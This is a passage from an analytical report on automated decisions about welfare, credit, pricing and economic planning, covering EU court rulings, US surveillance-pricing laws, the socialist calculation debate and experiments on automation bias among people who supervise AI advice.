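The first major court ruling in this area came from the Netherlands. SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, let Dutch agencies combine their records on residents and search them for people who resembled known fraudsters. Privacy groups, the trade union federation FNV and several individuals sued. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the system violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and warned that it could lead to discrimination, as DutchNews (2020) reported.

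The judges accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud. They objected that the government kept the risk model secret, so neither the people it scored nor the court could check how it worked. The court might have accepted a published model. It did not decide whether a SyRI report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because it could strike down the law without doing so.

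Robodebt would have met Article 22's conditions in the many cases where no official looked at the debt. The Dutch childcare model is a less clear case because officials reviewed the files. But payments stopped when the model selected a family, before any review, and that suspension itself looks like a decision.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score counts as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This makes it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign off on an automated result. The case began when a bank refused someone a loan and the applicant asked Schufa how it had calculated the score. Schufa gave only a general outline, called the details a trade secret, and argued that it merely supplied information while the bank decided. The court recognised that this would leave the applicant unable to get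 an explanation from either company, since the bank didn't know how the score was calculated and Schufa denied having made a decision.

By the same reasoning, a welfare fraud score could count as the decision if officials nearly always follow it. The rule would probably not have covered Smart Check as long as the investigators reached their own conclusions, though an applicant might argue that a home visit is itself a significant effect.

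In February 2025 the same court explained what the person is entitled to know. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer must get an intelligible account of the procedure and of how it used her data. A formula alone is not enough, and if the company claims trade secrecy, a court or regulator must weigh the competing interests. The Dutch parents who kept asking which document was missing needed an explanation like this. Such explanations would also help meet the demand in *Magnifica Humanitas* that people be able to contest automated decisions about services and credit.

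But a right to human review does little good if the reviewer has no better information than the model used. If European rules had applied in Togo, a villager whom the phone model rejected could have asked for a person to reconsider. An official in Lomé would have had the same phone records and no register to compare them with. Somebody would have had to visit the village, and the government had turned to phone data to avoid such visits.

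### Profiling or random checks

Dutch agencies continued to profile people after the SyRI ruling. In May 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism called on the government to halt its current uses of data-driven profiling. The commission reported "explosive growth" in linked government data, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). It cited the childcare scandal and checks on student grants that had selected students with a migration background more often than others.

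The inquiry proposed random sampling or, where possible, checking everyone. Its co-chair, Sennay Ghebreab, told the University of Amsterdam (2026) that research finds random sampling at least as effective as profiling. That can't be true everywhere, because a model that predicts errors better than chance will find more of them per check than random sampling will. If 5 per cent of claims contain an error, a thousand random checks will find about 50, while a thousand checks chosen by a model that doubles the chance of finding one will find about 100.

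Random checks also show how common errors are in each group, an advantage those numbers don't reflect. If an office investigates mainly foreign applicants, most of the errors it finds will be theirs, and a model trained on those files will send investigators back to the same people. Random selection also accuses nobody, and the office can tell applicants that they were chosen by chance. But the 950 people with correct claims still have to find their papers, and an office that replaced its model with random checks but kept the old Dutch penalties would still ruin families over a missing signature.

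The commission would allow profiling again if the government first showed that it works and doesn't discriminate. According to DutchNews' *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission’s push* (2026), on 19 May the home affairs minister ruled out making the commission's discrimination test compulsory for government bodies, despite a parliamentary motion in favour. The AI Act's postponed rule on human oversight will cover AI that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits.

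## AI as planner or price-setter for a whole economy

Welfare offices distribute only a small part of what an economy produces. Wages, rents and prices distribute most of the rest, and the broadest form of the claim about goods is that AI should not control this distribution either. AI could do so if a government let software plan what factories make and who receives it, or if companies let software decide what each customer pays.

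### What the Vatican says about markets

In the second chapter of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV relies on the universal destination of goods, the Catholic principle that the earth's goods are for everyone. The Church accepts private property as usually a good way of getting goods looked after and used, but teaches that an owner's right gives way to someone else's extreme need. Thomas Aquinas held that a starving man with no other way to live does not commit theft if he takes bread, openly or secretly.

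Leo extends the principle from land and bread to technology. He writes that when knowledge and technology stay in a few hands without adequate sharing, this creates an imbalance "that contradicts the universal destination of goods". Noema's *Pope Leo*, which quotes the passage, connects it with the 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum*, which called for as many people as possible to become owners. On that reading, the remedy is for ordinary people to own shares in the machines, which is very different from a planned economy.

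In the extracts in Newsday (2026), Leo also writes that societies with AI and robots can no longer depend "solely" on the market's "invisible hand", Adam Smith's phrase for how people who pursue their own gain can end up serving others. He wants politicians to steer policy towards dignified work and a fair distribution of the benefits of innovation. In *Markets, mercy, and true prudence*, Alden Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the US Federal Trade Commission, accepts the moral aim but replies that "good moral ends do not guarantee sound economic means". That's true, but Leo wrote "solely" and is asking for policy alongside markets, and nearly every government already has such policies.

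*Antiqua et Nova* has a similar qualifier. In paragraph 65, the dicasteries warn against turning over the economy and finance "entirely" to digital technology. Their reason is that digital systems tend to be more uniform and impersonal than communities with a place and a history, so people would lose solutions that they can now reach by talking to each other. Think of a village bank whose manager lets a farmer skip two payments after a bad harvest. If every bank rents the same lending program, the farmer gets the same refusal everywhere. (The program might be kinder to the farmer whom the manager has never liked.)

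### Prices and the planner's knowledge

Economists have argued for a century about whether anyone could plan a whole economy. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not choose rationally between methods of production. A new railway, for example, could cross a valley on a steel bridge or go round it on a longer track. A private company adds up the cost of each route in money. But if the state owns every steel mill and crane, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices, and planners can only compare tonnes of steel with hours of digging.

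The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself, raising them when there was a shortage and lowering them when there was a surplus. Friedrich Hayek answered in 1945 that arithmetic had never been the board's main difficulty. As *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) reconstructs his argument, the facts a planner needs are spread across many people, and many of those facts concern particular circumstances of time and place. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine fails, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know about the mine.

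By 1967 Lange thought electronic computers had settled the matter. His trial-and-error procedure was a way of solving a large set of equations, he reasoned, and a computer could solve them directly. He now saw the market as an old, slow device for doing the same job. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell worked out the idea in detail in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993).

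Their method starts from a table of what each industry uses. Suppose an economy makes only electricity and steel. Each unit of electricity takes 0.2 units of steel to make, and each unit of steel takes 0.5 units of electricity. Households want 90 units of electricity. Making those takes 18 units of steel, which require another 9 units of electricity, which require another 1.8 units of steel, and so on. The additions shrink quickly, and the totals settle at 100 units of electricity and 20 of steel. In standard notation, total output x must satisfy x = Ax + d, where A is the table of inputs and d is what households want. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) also uses this notation. An economy with millions of products needs a huge table, but most of its entries are zero because each product uses few of the others, so a computer can do these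 rounds of calculation fast.

The same table can be used to answer Mises. Suppose a unit of electricity also takes 1 hour of direct labour and a unit of steel takes 4. Including the labour in their inputs, electricity takes 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 hours per unit and steel takes 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 hours. The planners can then compare the bridge with the longer track in hours of work. Cockshott and Cottrell would keep a market in consumer goods. If shoppers bid the price of a good well above its labour content, the planners would make more of it.

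Labour hours are an imperfect measure because two metals that take equal work to mine would be valued equally even if one was about to run out. Planners could add limits to account for scarcity. Hayek's objection is harder to answer because it concerns where the power station's steel figure of 0.2 comes from. The station's operators may know that they could manage with 0.15, or that a turbine is about to fail. They may also withhold this, since a plant that admits it can manage with less steel will get less the next year.

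### What current AI changes

The collapse of the Soviet Union discredited planning "for over a generation" (Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*), but AI has revived the case for it. In a fair summary by Dawid Megger, a critic, proponents hold that socialist systems failed largely for lack of computing power, which machine learning and large data sets now supply (Megger (2025), in *Central Planning, Computing Technology, and Economic Problems*). Some economists who are not socialists think the question is at least open again. Acemoglu (2023) wrote that AI may have fundamentally changed the situation even if Hayek was right about decentralisation, and Gmeiner and Harper (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and economic planning*, argued that advances in AI give reasonable grounds to question the old verdict on planning.

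The most attractive version puts voters in charge. Kellick's *AI, Technocracy, and the System Question* describes a proposal in which people set priorities and limits democratically, algorithms find the best allocation within them, and constant feedback corrects the plan. This is the form of reservation in which people set a rule and a machine applies it, on the scale of a country.

Better data collection weakens Hayek's objection, because much of what he called knowledge of time and place was information that nobody had written down. A shop's till now records in a second what a Soviet planner learned from a quarterly return, and sensors can detect a failing turbine without a report from staff.

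His followers now put more weight on other points, including that software needs something meaningful to process. FEE's *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026) makes this argument about Cybersyn, the system that Chile's socialist government began building in the early 1970s to send factory data to a central operations room. A model that learned costs from today's market prices would have nothing to update them with if planners abolished the markets. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a preprint, likewise argues that people who think large AI models have made Hayek obsolete misjudge what kind of knowledge those models contain.

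A planner also cannot record preferences for products that nobody has imagined yet, as with smartphones in 1990. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that planning removes entrepreneurs, the people who act on a hunch about what others will want, and that no AI can recreate them. The first claim is persuasive, but the second is a risky forecast about AI. Still, an AI that behaved like an entrepreneur would try things that other entrepreneurs thought foolish, with resources it could lose, and a thousand such AIs competing would look much more like a market than a plan.

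*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) tries to settle the argument with a theorem. It defines a problem called CALC: given a policy objective and any economy that its formal language can describe, determine whether some allocation achieves the objective. It proves that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. The proof has a machine-checked companion, so an error in the mathematics is unlikely. The weakness is in applying the theorem to planners, who don't face every case. Similarly, no algorithm can determine for every possible computer program whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers can show that particular programs do. A planner has only one economy to manage and might settle for improving it. The limit would also apply to private firms' computers.

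Simulations that favour planning have not settled whether it works better than a market. Fernández Salguero built artificial economies with 150 industries and 140 firms and let a computational planner and a market run each of them. The score combined eleven kinds of failure, including unmet needs, inequality and pollution, so lower was better. The planner averaged 0.10 and the market 0.31, and the planner did better in all fifteen main runs. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left about 8 per cent of essential demand unmet and the market 78 per cent.

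Fernández Salguero attributes most of these startling numbers to how the simulation was set up. The planner used the table of inputs directly, while the market's firms ignored it. In a typical run, about 41 per cent of industries had no firm to produce anything, and some had to be empty because there were only 140 firms for 150 industries. The program also fixed the planner's violations of rights at zero, so it could not lose points for them. Fernández Salguero presents the paper as a prototype for fairer tests, which seems right.

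### Twelve units and two households

Even a planner with perfect data and unlimited computing power would need an objective function. Suppose it has to divide twelve units of a good between two households. Household A gains 3 from each unit, perhaps because someone there is ill, and household B gains 1.

| Rule | Units to A | Units to B | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the total gain as large as possible | 12 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
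| Make the smaller gain as large as possible | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Equal shares | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Sell to the households, if A has $2 and B has $10 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 16 |

The arithmetic is simple. A faster computer would give the same four answers, and nothing in the data determines which one to choose. The second rule takes nine units away from the household that benefits most from them and halves the total, although it sounds the most compassionate. The first leaves B with nothing, which would violate the principle of the universal destination of goods if the good were food, but that principle doesn't determine which of the other rows to choose.

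The last row is there because a market has an implicit rule too. If both households spend all their money, the price settles at $1 a unit and B gets ten units for no better reason than being richer. Prices carry the information Hayek admired, but they count each person's wants in proportion to what that person can pay. (Give both households $6 and the market produces the equal shares in the third row.)

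The rule also affects whether the planner's data stay perfect, because it determines which false claims benefit a household. If the households know that the planner maximises the total, B can get all twelve units by claiming to gain 4 from each. If they know that it maximises the smaller gain, A can get six units instead of three by claiming to gain only 1 from each. Fernández Salguero's simulation included a test in which exaggerating brought no benefit, but the test covered only one pattern of exaggeration and one set of penalties.

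### A different price for each customer

No country has let an AI plan its economy, but companies already let software set prices. Some of it changes a price for everybody, as when fares rise in the rain. Some of it uses competitors' data, which can help landlords or shops raise prices together without meeting. Personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, uses a company's data about a customer to estimate the most they would pay. The software learns to make this estimate by showing different prices to different people, recording who buys, and looking for patterns in their location, past purchases or phones.

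Whether personal pricing hurts poorer customers depends on what the product costs to make and what each customer would pay. Suppose one customer would pay up to $10 for a meal and another up to $6, and the meal costs $4 to make. A restaurant that must charge one price makes a profit of $6 by selling one meal at $10 and only $4 by selling two at $6, so it charges $10 and the second customer gets no meal. With personal prices, it charges them $10 and $6, makes $8, and serves both. If the meal costs $1 instead, the best single price is $6, which makes $10 from two sales. Personal prices raise the profit to $14, but the extra $4 comes entirely from the first customer, and the second still pays $6.

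The example also assumes that people who would pay more are richer, but they may just be desperate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave some cases in August 2026, which Willkie (2026) lists: a delivery company charges more because data suggest that the customer can't easily leave home, a hotel charges more to a guest who is travelling to a funeral, and a ride company charges more because the customer has no rival's app on their phone. In such cases, pricing by willingness to pay charges the most to the person with the greatest need, which is roughly the opposite of how Michael Walzer thought a society should share out necessities.

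The best-known investigation concerned Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), produced with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, had 437 shoppers in four cities add the same items from the same store to their online carts at the same moment, without buying them. Nearly three-quarters of the items had two to five different prices, and basket totals varied by 7 per cent on average, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Study found Instacart showed different prices to different shoppers*. The widest gap for a single item was 23 per cent, according to CBS News' *Instacart's AI-enabled pricing may bump up your grocery costs*.

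Instacart told CBS (2025) that these were tests, that prices never changed in real time and that retailers have long tested prices in physical stores. Eleven days later it ended the programme, which Fortune (2025) says was meant to show retailers what customers would pay. The experiment was well designed to detect price differences, but it could not show that personal data determined which price each customer saw, because a test that assigned prices at random would look the same. The researchers' estimate that a family could lose $1,200 a year also seems high. It is 7 per cent of about $17,000 of groceries, so it applies to a family that always gets prices at the high end of the range, and under random tests a family would sometimes get the low end.

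### Laws of 2025 and 2026

American states have moved quickly. The table follows Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a law firm's survey from September 2026.

| State | What the law does | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Makes sellers disclose that an algorithm set a price using the customer's personal data | November 2025 |
| California | Bans shared pricing algorithms that use competitors' data, if they form part of a conspiracy to restrain trade or someone coerces a business to follow them | January 2026 |
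| Maryland | Bars large food shops and food-delivery services from using personal data to charge a particular customer more for untaxed food | October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Bars retailers and delivery services from pricing by personal data, with exceptions, and makes many other online sellers disclose it | July 2027 |
| New Jersey | Bars pricing groceries and household goods by personal data, with exceptions | August 2027 |

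Industry groups challenged New York's disclosure rule as a violation of free speech, but a federal judge upheld the rule, according to MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws*. The state's legislature went further in June 2026 and passed a general ban on surveillance pricing, the One Fair Price Act. EPIC, a privacy group, wants the governor to sign it, arguing that personal prices exploit people when they are vulnerable and can discriminate by race (*New York Becomes Third State to Pass Surveillance Pricing Ban*, 2026). The state's Business Council urged a veto in December, arguing that the bill would also curb personalised discounts (Bolt, *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto*, 2026).

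The $4 meal shows that the Business Council has a point, but discounts are also the easiest way around these laws. A restaurant that may not charge one customer $4 extra can set the price at $10 and send everyone else a coupon for $4 off. To prevent this, New Jersey requires sellers to publish who qualifies for a discount and to offer it to everyone who does. Maryland's law has a different loophole, because legislators removed wording that would have stopped shops from using personal data to raise prices for a *group* of consumers. A shop that sorts its customers into a few hundred types may therefore face little legal risk.

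At the federal level, the FTC concedes in its proposed policy of 19 August that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalised pricing outright (InfoLawGroup, *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone*, 2026), but it can act against companies that hide the practice. In October it ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to hand over information about their practices (FTC, 2026).

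None of these laws requires a person to set the price. Maryland's definition doesn't mention algorithms, so a grocer who looked up customers by hand and charged the desperate ones more would also break the law. The legislators objected to the information used to set the price, not to a machine setting it.

### Machine planners, central planners and private owners

People who say AI should not run the economy may be raising any of three objections, and addressing one can make another worse.

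One kind of objection to machine planning would apply even without a central plan, for instance if ten thousand separate firms each let software decide what to make and charge. Paragraph 65 of *Antiqua et Nova* mostly raises this kind of objection. It is weak when applied to a program that reprices milk, since a clerk doing the same task brings little conscience to it. It is stronger when software decides whether to close a town's only pharmacy, because the residents might have persuaded the owner to accept an arrangement that was not among any program's options.

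Mises and Hayek objected to central planning by anyone, and a committee of economists working by hand would have failed their test sooner than a computer. Their objection overlaps with that of the dicasteries because both value what local people know. They disagree about impersonality, which the dicasteries regret but Hayek considered one of the merits of prices. The Catholic principle of subsidiarity, which leaves decisions to the smallest body able to make them, is a separate reason to distrust a central plan.

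Better AI may answer the objection about knowledge, but not the one about power. Under a single plan, a person who quarrels with an employer or a shop has no other to try. Econlib's *Socialist Fantasies* asks whether people should use a computer this way even if it worked, and whether that would be liberating or enslaving. Kellick's voters are supposed to prevent enslavement. They could vote on a minimum for household B, but not on millions of trade-offs between steel and electricity, so whoever writes the software will decide the rest, much as the statisticians behind the British liver score did with a single number.

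The third objection, to private control of the machine, is the one that the universal destination of goods supports most directly. In paragraph 64 the dicasteries worry that a few large corporations will keep the value that AI creates for the businesses using it. If one company's software set prices in most of a country's food shops, that company would have some of a central planner's power without answering to voters. Replacing the software with human analysts would not solve that problem.

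Nationalising the company would answer the third objection but make the second worse. Breaking it into fifty competitors would help with both, provided they didn't all use the same data, but software would still set the prices. The same is true of the wide ownership that Noema finds in the encyclical. If a grocery co-operative owned by its shoppers let an AI set every price and paid the profits back to them, the only remaining objection would be to AI setting prices at all.

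## Experiments on people who supervise machine decisions

Most of the compromises described so far require a person to approve what a machine proposes. For example, an officer approves each target, or a physician approves each refusal of care. These compromises rest on the assumption that whoever approves a decision also controls it. Experimenters can test that assumption by giving people advice from a machine that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they correct its errors.

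### Judging targets

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated drone strikes with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told all participants that it could make mistakes.

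When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Accuracy in those trials fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online, which is worse than guessing.

These participants' behaviour made sense given what they believed. Suppose a participant thinks that she is right 70 per cent of the time and the robot 85 per cent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the robot is (0.3 × 0.85) ÷ (0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.15), or 71 per cent, so she should switch. The online participants did rate the robot as better at the task than themselves. They were wrong about this, and they couldn't find out because nobody told them which of their earlier answers had been right. An officer who approves air strikes may be in the same position if the army never finds out who died.

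The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a somewhat more realistic task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. People had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then got advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

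Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people who knew a little and 16 per cent among those who knew the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. But many people had good reason to change their answers on anyone's advice, because in the practice rounds they identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of 5, barely better than guessing.

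In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where looking carefully was enough to find the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent. The cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser was thoroughly tested as when told it was still in training, but the description made little difference to the civilians.

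This is encouraging evidence about military training, with some reservations. The civilians took the survey in 2022, when most people had much less experience of AI. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent right in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, although the researchers adjusted for that.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected *correct* AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people underuse machines more often than they overuse them. That figure looks too high, because it seems to include people who had nothing to change, their first answer having already matched the advice. It covers 516 of the cadets' trials, close to the 524 expected if it included every easier round with AI advice.

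People supervising military systems have still made fatal mistakes, both by rejecting a machine's output and by relying on it. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's computer system. In 2003 crews of Patriot missile batteries made the opposite mistake in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these accidents partly to faulty automated identification and partly to a habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

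Soldiers appear to be warier when a machine offers moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, participants often questioned whether an AI adviser could understand ethics, and none reported following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." The robot in the drone experiments made only a factual claim, that the image had shown enemies or civilians, and most people it disagreed with accepted the claim. This is a problem for the Vatican's division of labour, in which machines calculate and people judge, because an officer who makes every moral judgment personally can still kill the wrong people by relying on a machine that gets the facts wrong.

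### Diagnosing patients

Doctors have more expertise than the volunteers in the drone experiments, and they can usually check a machine's advice against the patient's records. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists were asked to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

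| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group went wrong on more than half of the misleading cases.

In 2025, researchers in Pakistan ran the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The half who received the model's ordinary advice scored 84.9 per cent, while the half who received advice with serious errors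 planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent.

After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If all of it came from the three cases with planted errors, the physicians lost about 28 points on each of those. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

The trial exaggerates the harm in one sense, because nobody would sell a tool that is wrong half the time. But a more accurate tool may leave its supervisor less able to notice the mistakes it does make. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a tool errs once in 1,000 cases and a doctor reviews 20 cases an hour, she will meet one error in every 50 hours of work, after agreeing with about 999 correct recommendations.

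*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which researchers could not tell the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who did not. This is some evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments, though the result would have been much the same if they had ignored it.

### Officials, lenders and teachers

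Studies in public administration commonly find that people respond to software, but not in the way the rule-makers intended. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment in public employment agencies. Caseworkers received predictions of how long each job seeker would stay unemployed, which were meant to shift their effort towards people at risk of long unemployment. The caseworkers kept the final say. They revised their beliefs and changed what they did, but did not shift their effort as planned.

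To study discrimination, European Commission researchers Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany to make lending and hiring decisions with AI recommendations. They followed the AI's recommendations equally often whether or not it was built to be fair (EU Policy Lab, 2025). The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions, though the professionals' own prejudices still influenced those decisions. Changing the software helped more than having someone review it, as it did with the American hospital program that underestimated the needs of Black patients.

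How a decision is labelled also affects how well people correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts, who were working teachers in Greece according to PsyPost, identical pieces of student work with a deliberately wrong score. When the score was too harsh, the teachers' revised mark was 22 per cent further from the correct mark if the score was labelled as coming from an AI instead of a person.

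The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An insurer or benefit office should therefore expect few rejections if its reviewers can accept a recommendation with one click but must write a page of reasons to reject it.

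All of these studies observe people for a limited time, and behaviour can change later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits.

### Teams and their better member

A supervisor who misses many errors may still be worth having if the person and the machine together do better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 comparisons from over 100 experiments. On average, teams scored 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) below the better of the person or the AI working alone. Teams did better than the person alone when the person was the better of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

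In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams of people and AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.35 standard deviations. On an exam with a standard deviation of 10 points, teams would score about 5 points higher than people alone and 3.5 points lower than the better of the two.

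The imaginary army discussed earlier fits this pattern. Officers alone make 50 wrongful attacks, the machine alone makes 20, and officers advised by the machine make 30. Someone who cares only about the number of mistakes should want to remove the officers, unless the army changes what they are allowed to do.

The army could let officers cancel an attack that the machine proposes but not order one that it advises against. They would still catch 5 of the machine's 20 mistakes but could no longer add 15 of their own, so wrongful attacks would fall to 15. However, officers would also cancel some lawful attacks in error. California's insurance law similarly lets software approve care but allows only a clinician to refuse it.

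The averages have other limits. Many of the pooled experiments concern tasks such as writing, which involve no supervision, and results varied widely between studies. The averages also give every error the same weight. Most people would want a reviewer who stops the machine from bombing a school, even if that reviewer also wrongly overrules it on ten trivial matters and so lowers the team's accuracy.

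### Who takes the blame

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), the American scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee such systems. Drawing on earlier research, he argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask, and that the policies make things worse by giving faulty systems a legitimacy they would not otherwise have. An agency can justify using an algorithm that would be too unreliable on its own by pointing to the official who checks its results. If the system then harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official for not noticing the problem.

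The Dutch childcare scandal fits the description closely, because the officials who reviewed families could not see why the model had selected them.

Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. Under this proposal, the public should be able to examine and approve both claims. On this view, a rule that only says "a human must review each case" is incomplete because it doesn't require the agency to justify the algorithm or show that the review works.

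Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system has an accident, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Public discussion focused on the pilots' errors. But automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, and then returned control to them just as the airspeed readings failed.

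A prosecution in Arizona followed the same pattern. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators also criticised the company's safety culture, and the software had not been designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

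Robert Sparrow worried that autonomous weapons would leave nobody to blame, but Elish's cases suggest that institutions usually blame someone, who may have had little control. A Cigna doctor who signs a refusal after 1.2 seconds is in that position, and so is an Israeli officer who approves a target after 20 seconds, if that report is accurate (Kahn and colleagues think early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong). Such people aren't necessarily innocent, since the driver in Arizona could have watched the road and a doctor can refuse to sign unread files. But punishing only them gives the company no reason to change the job.

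### What improves supervision

Green's claim that people cannot supervise machines is too strong if it means nothing helps. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Physicians with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

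*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases but changed how people worked with the model. Seventy clinicians and a customised GPT-4 each analysed a case. The program then set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Clinicians scored 75 per cent with conventional resources, 82 per cent when they consulted the AI after giving their own answer, and 85 per cent when the AI went first. The AI alone scored 87 per cent, which was not significantly higher. Since the model had performed about as well in the earlier trial, most of the improvement probably came from the procedure. Clinicians took ten to twelve minutes a case.

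Even this procedure had a weakness when the AI gave the second opinion, because it had already seen the clinician's answer. In 48 per cent of a sample of those cases, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. A doctor could easily mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

The format of an explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. A diagnosis alone, or a list of five possible diagnoses, produced no significant gain. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer in 30 per cent of cases with step-by-step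 reasoning and 80 per cent with the list.

But the model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where it was equally accurate in every format, the step-by-step version no longer had a significant effect. AI help made the least difference in those cases, so it is unclear from the study how much of the gain came from better supervision.

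*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested warnings on 72 physicians with AI training. They all used ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors planted in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's record on standard tests and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

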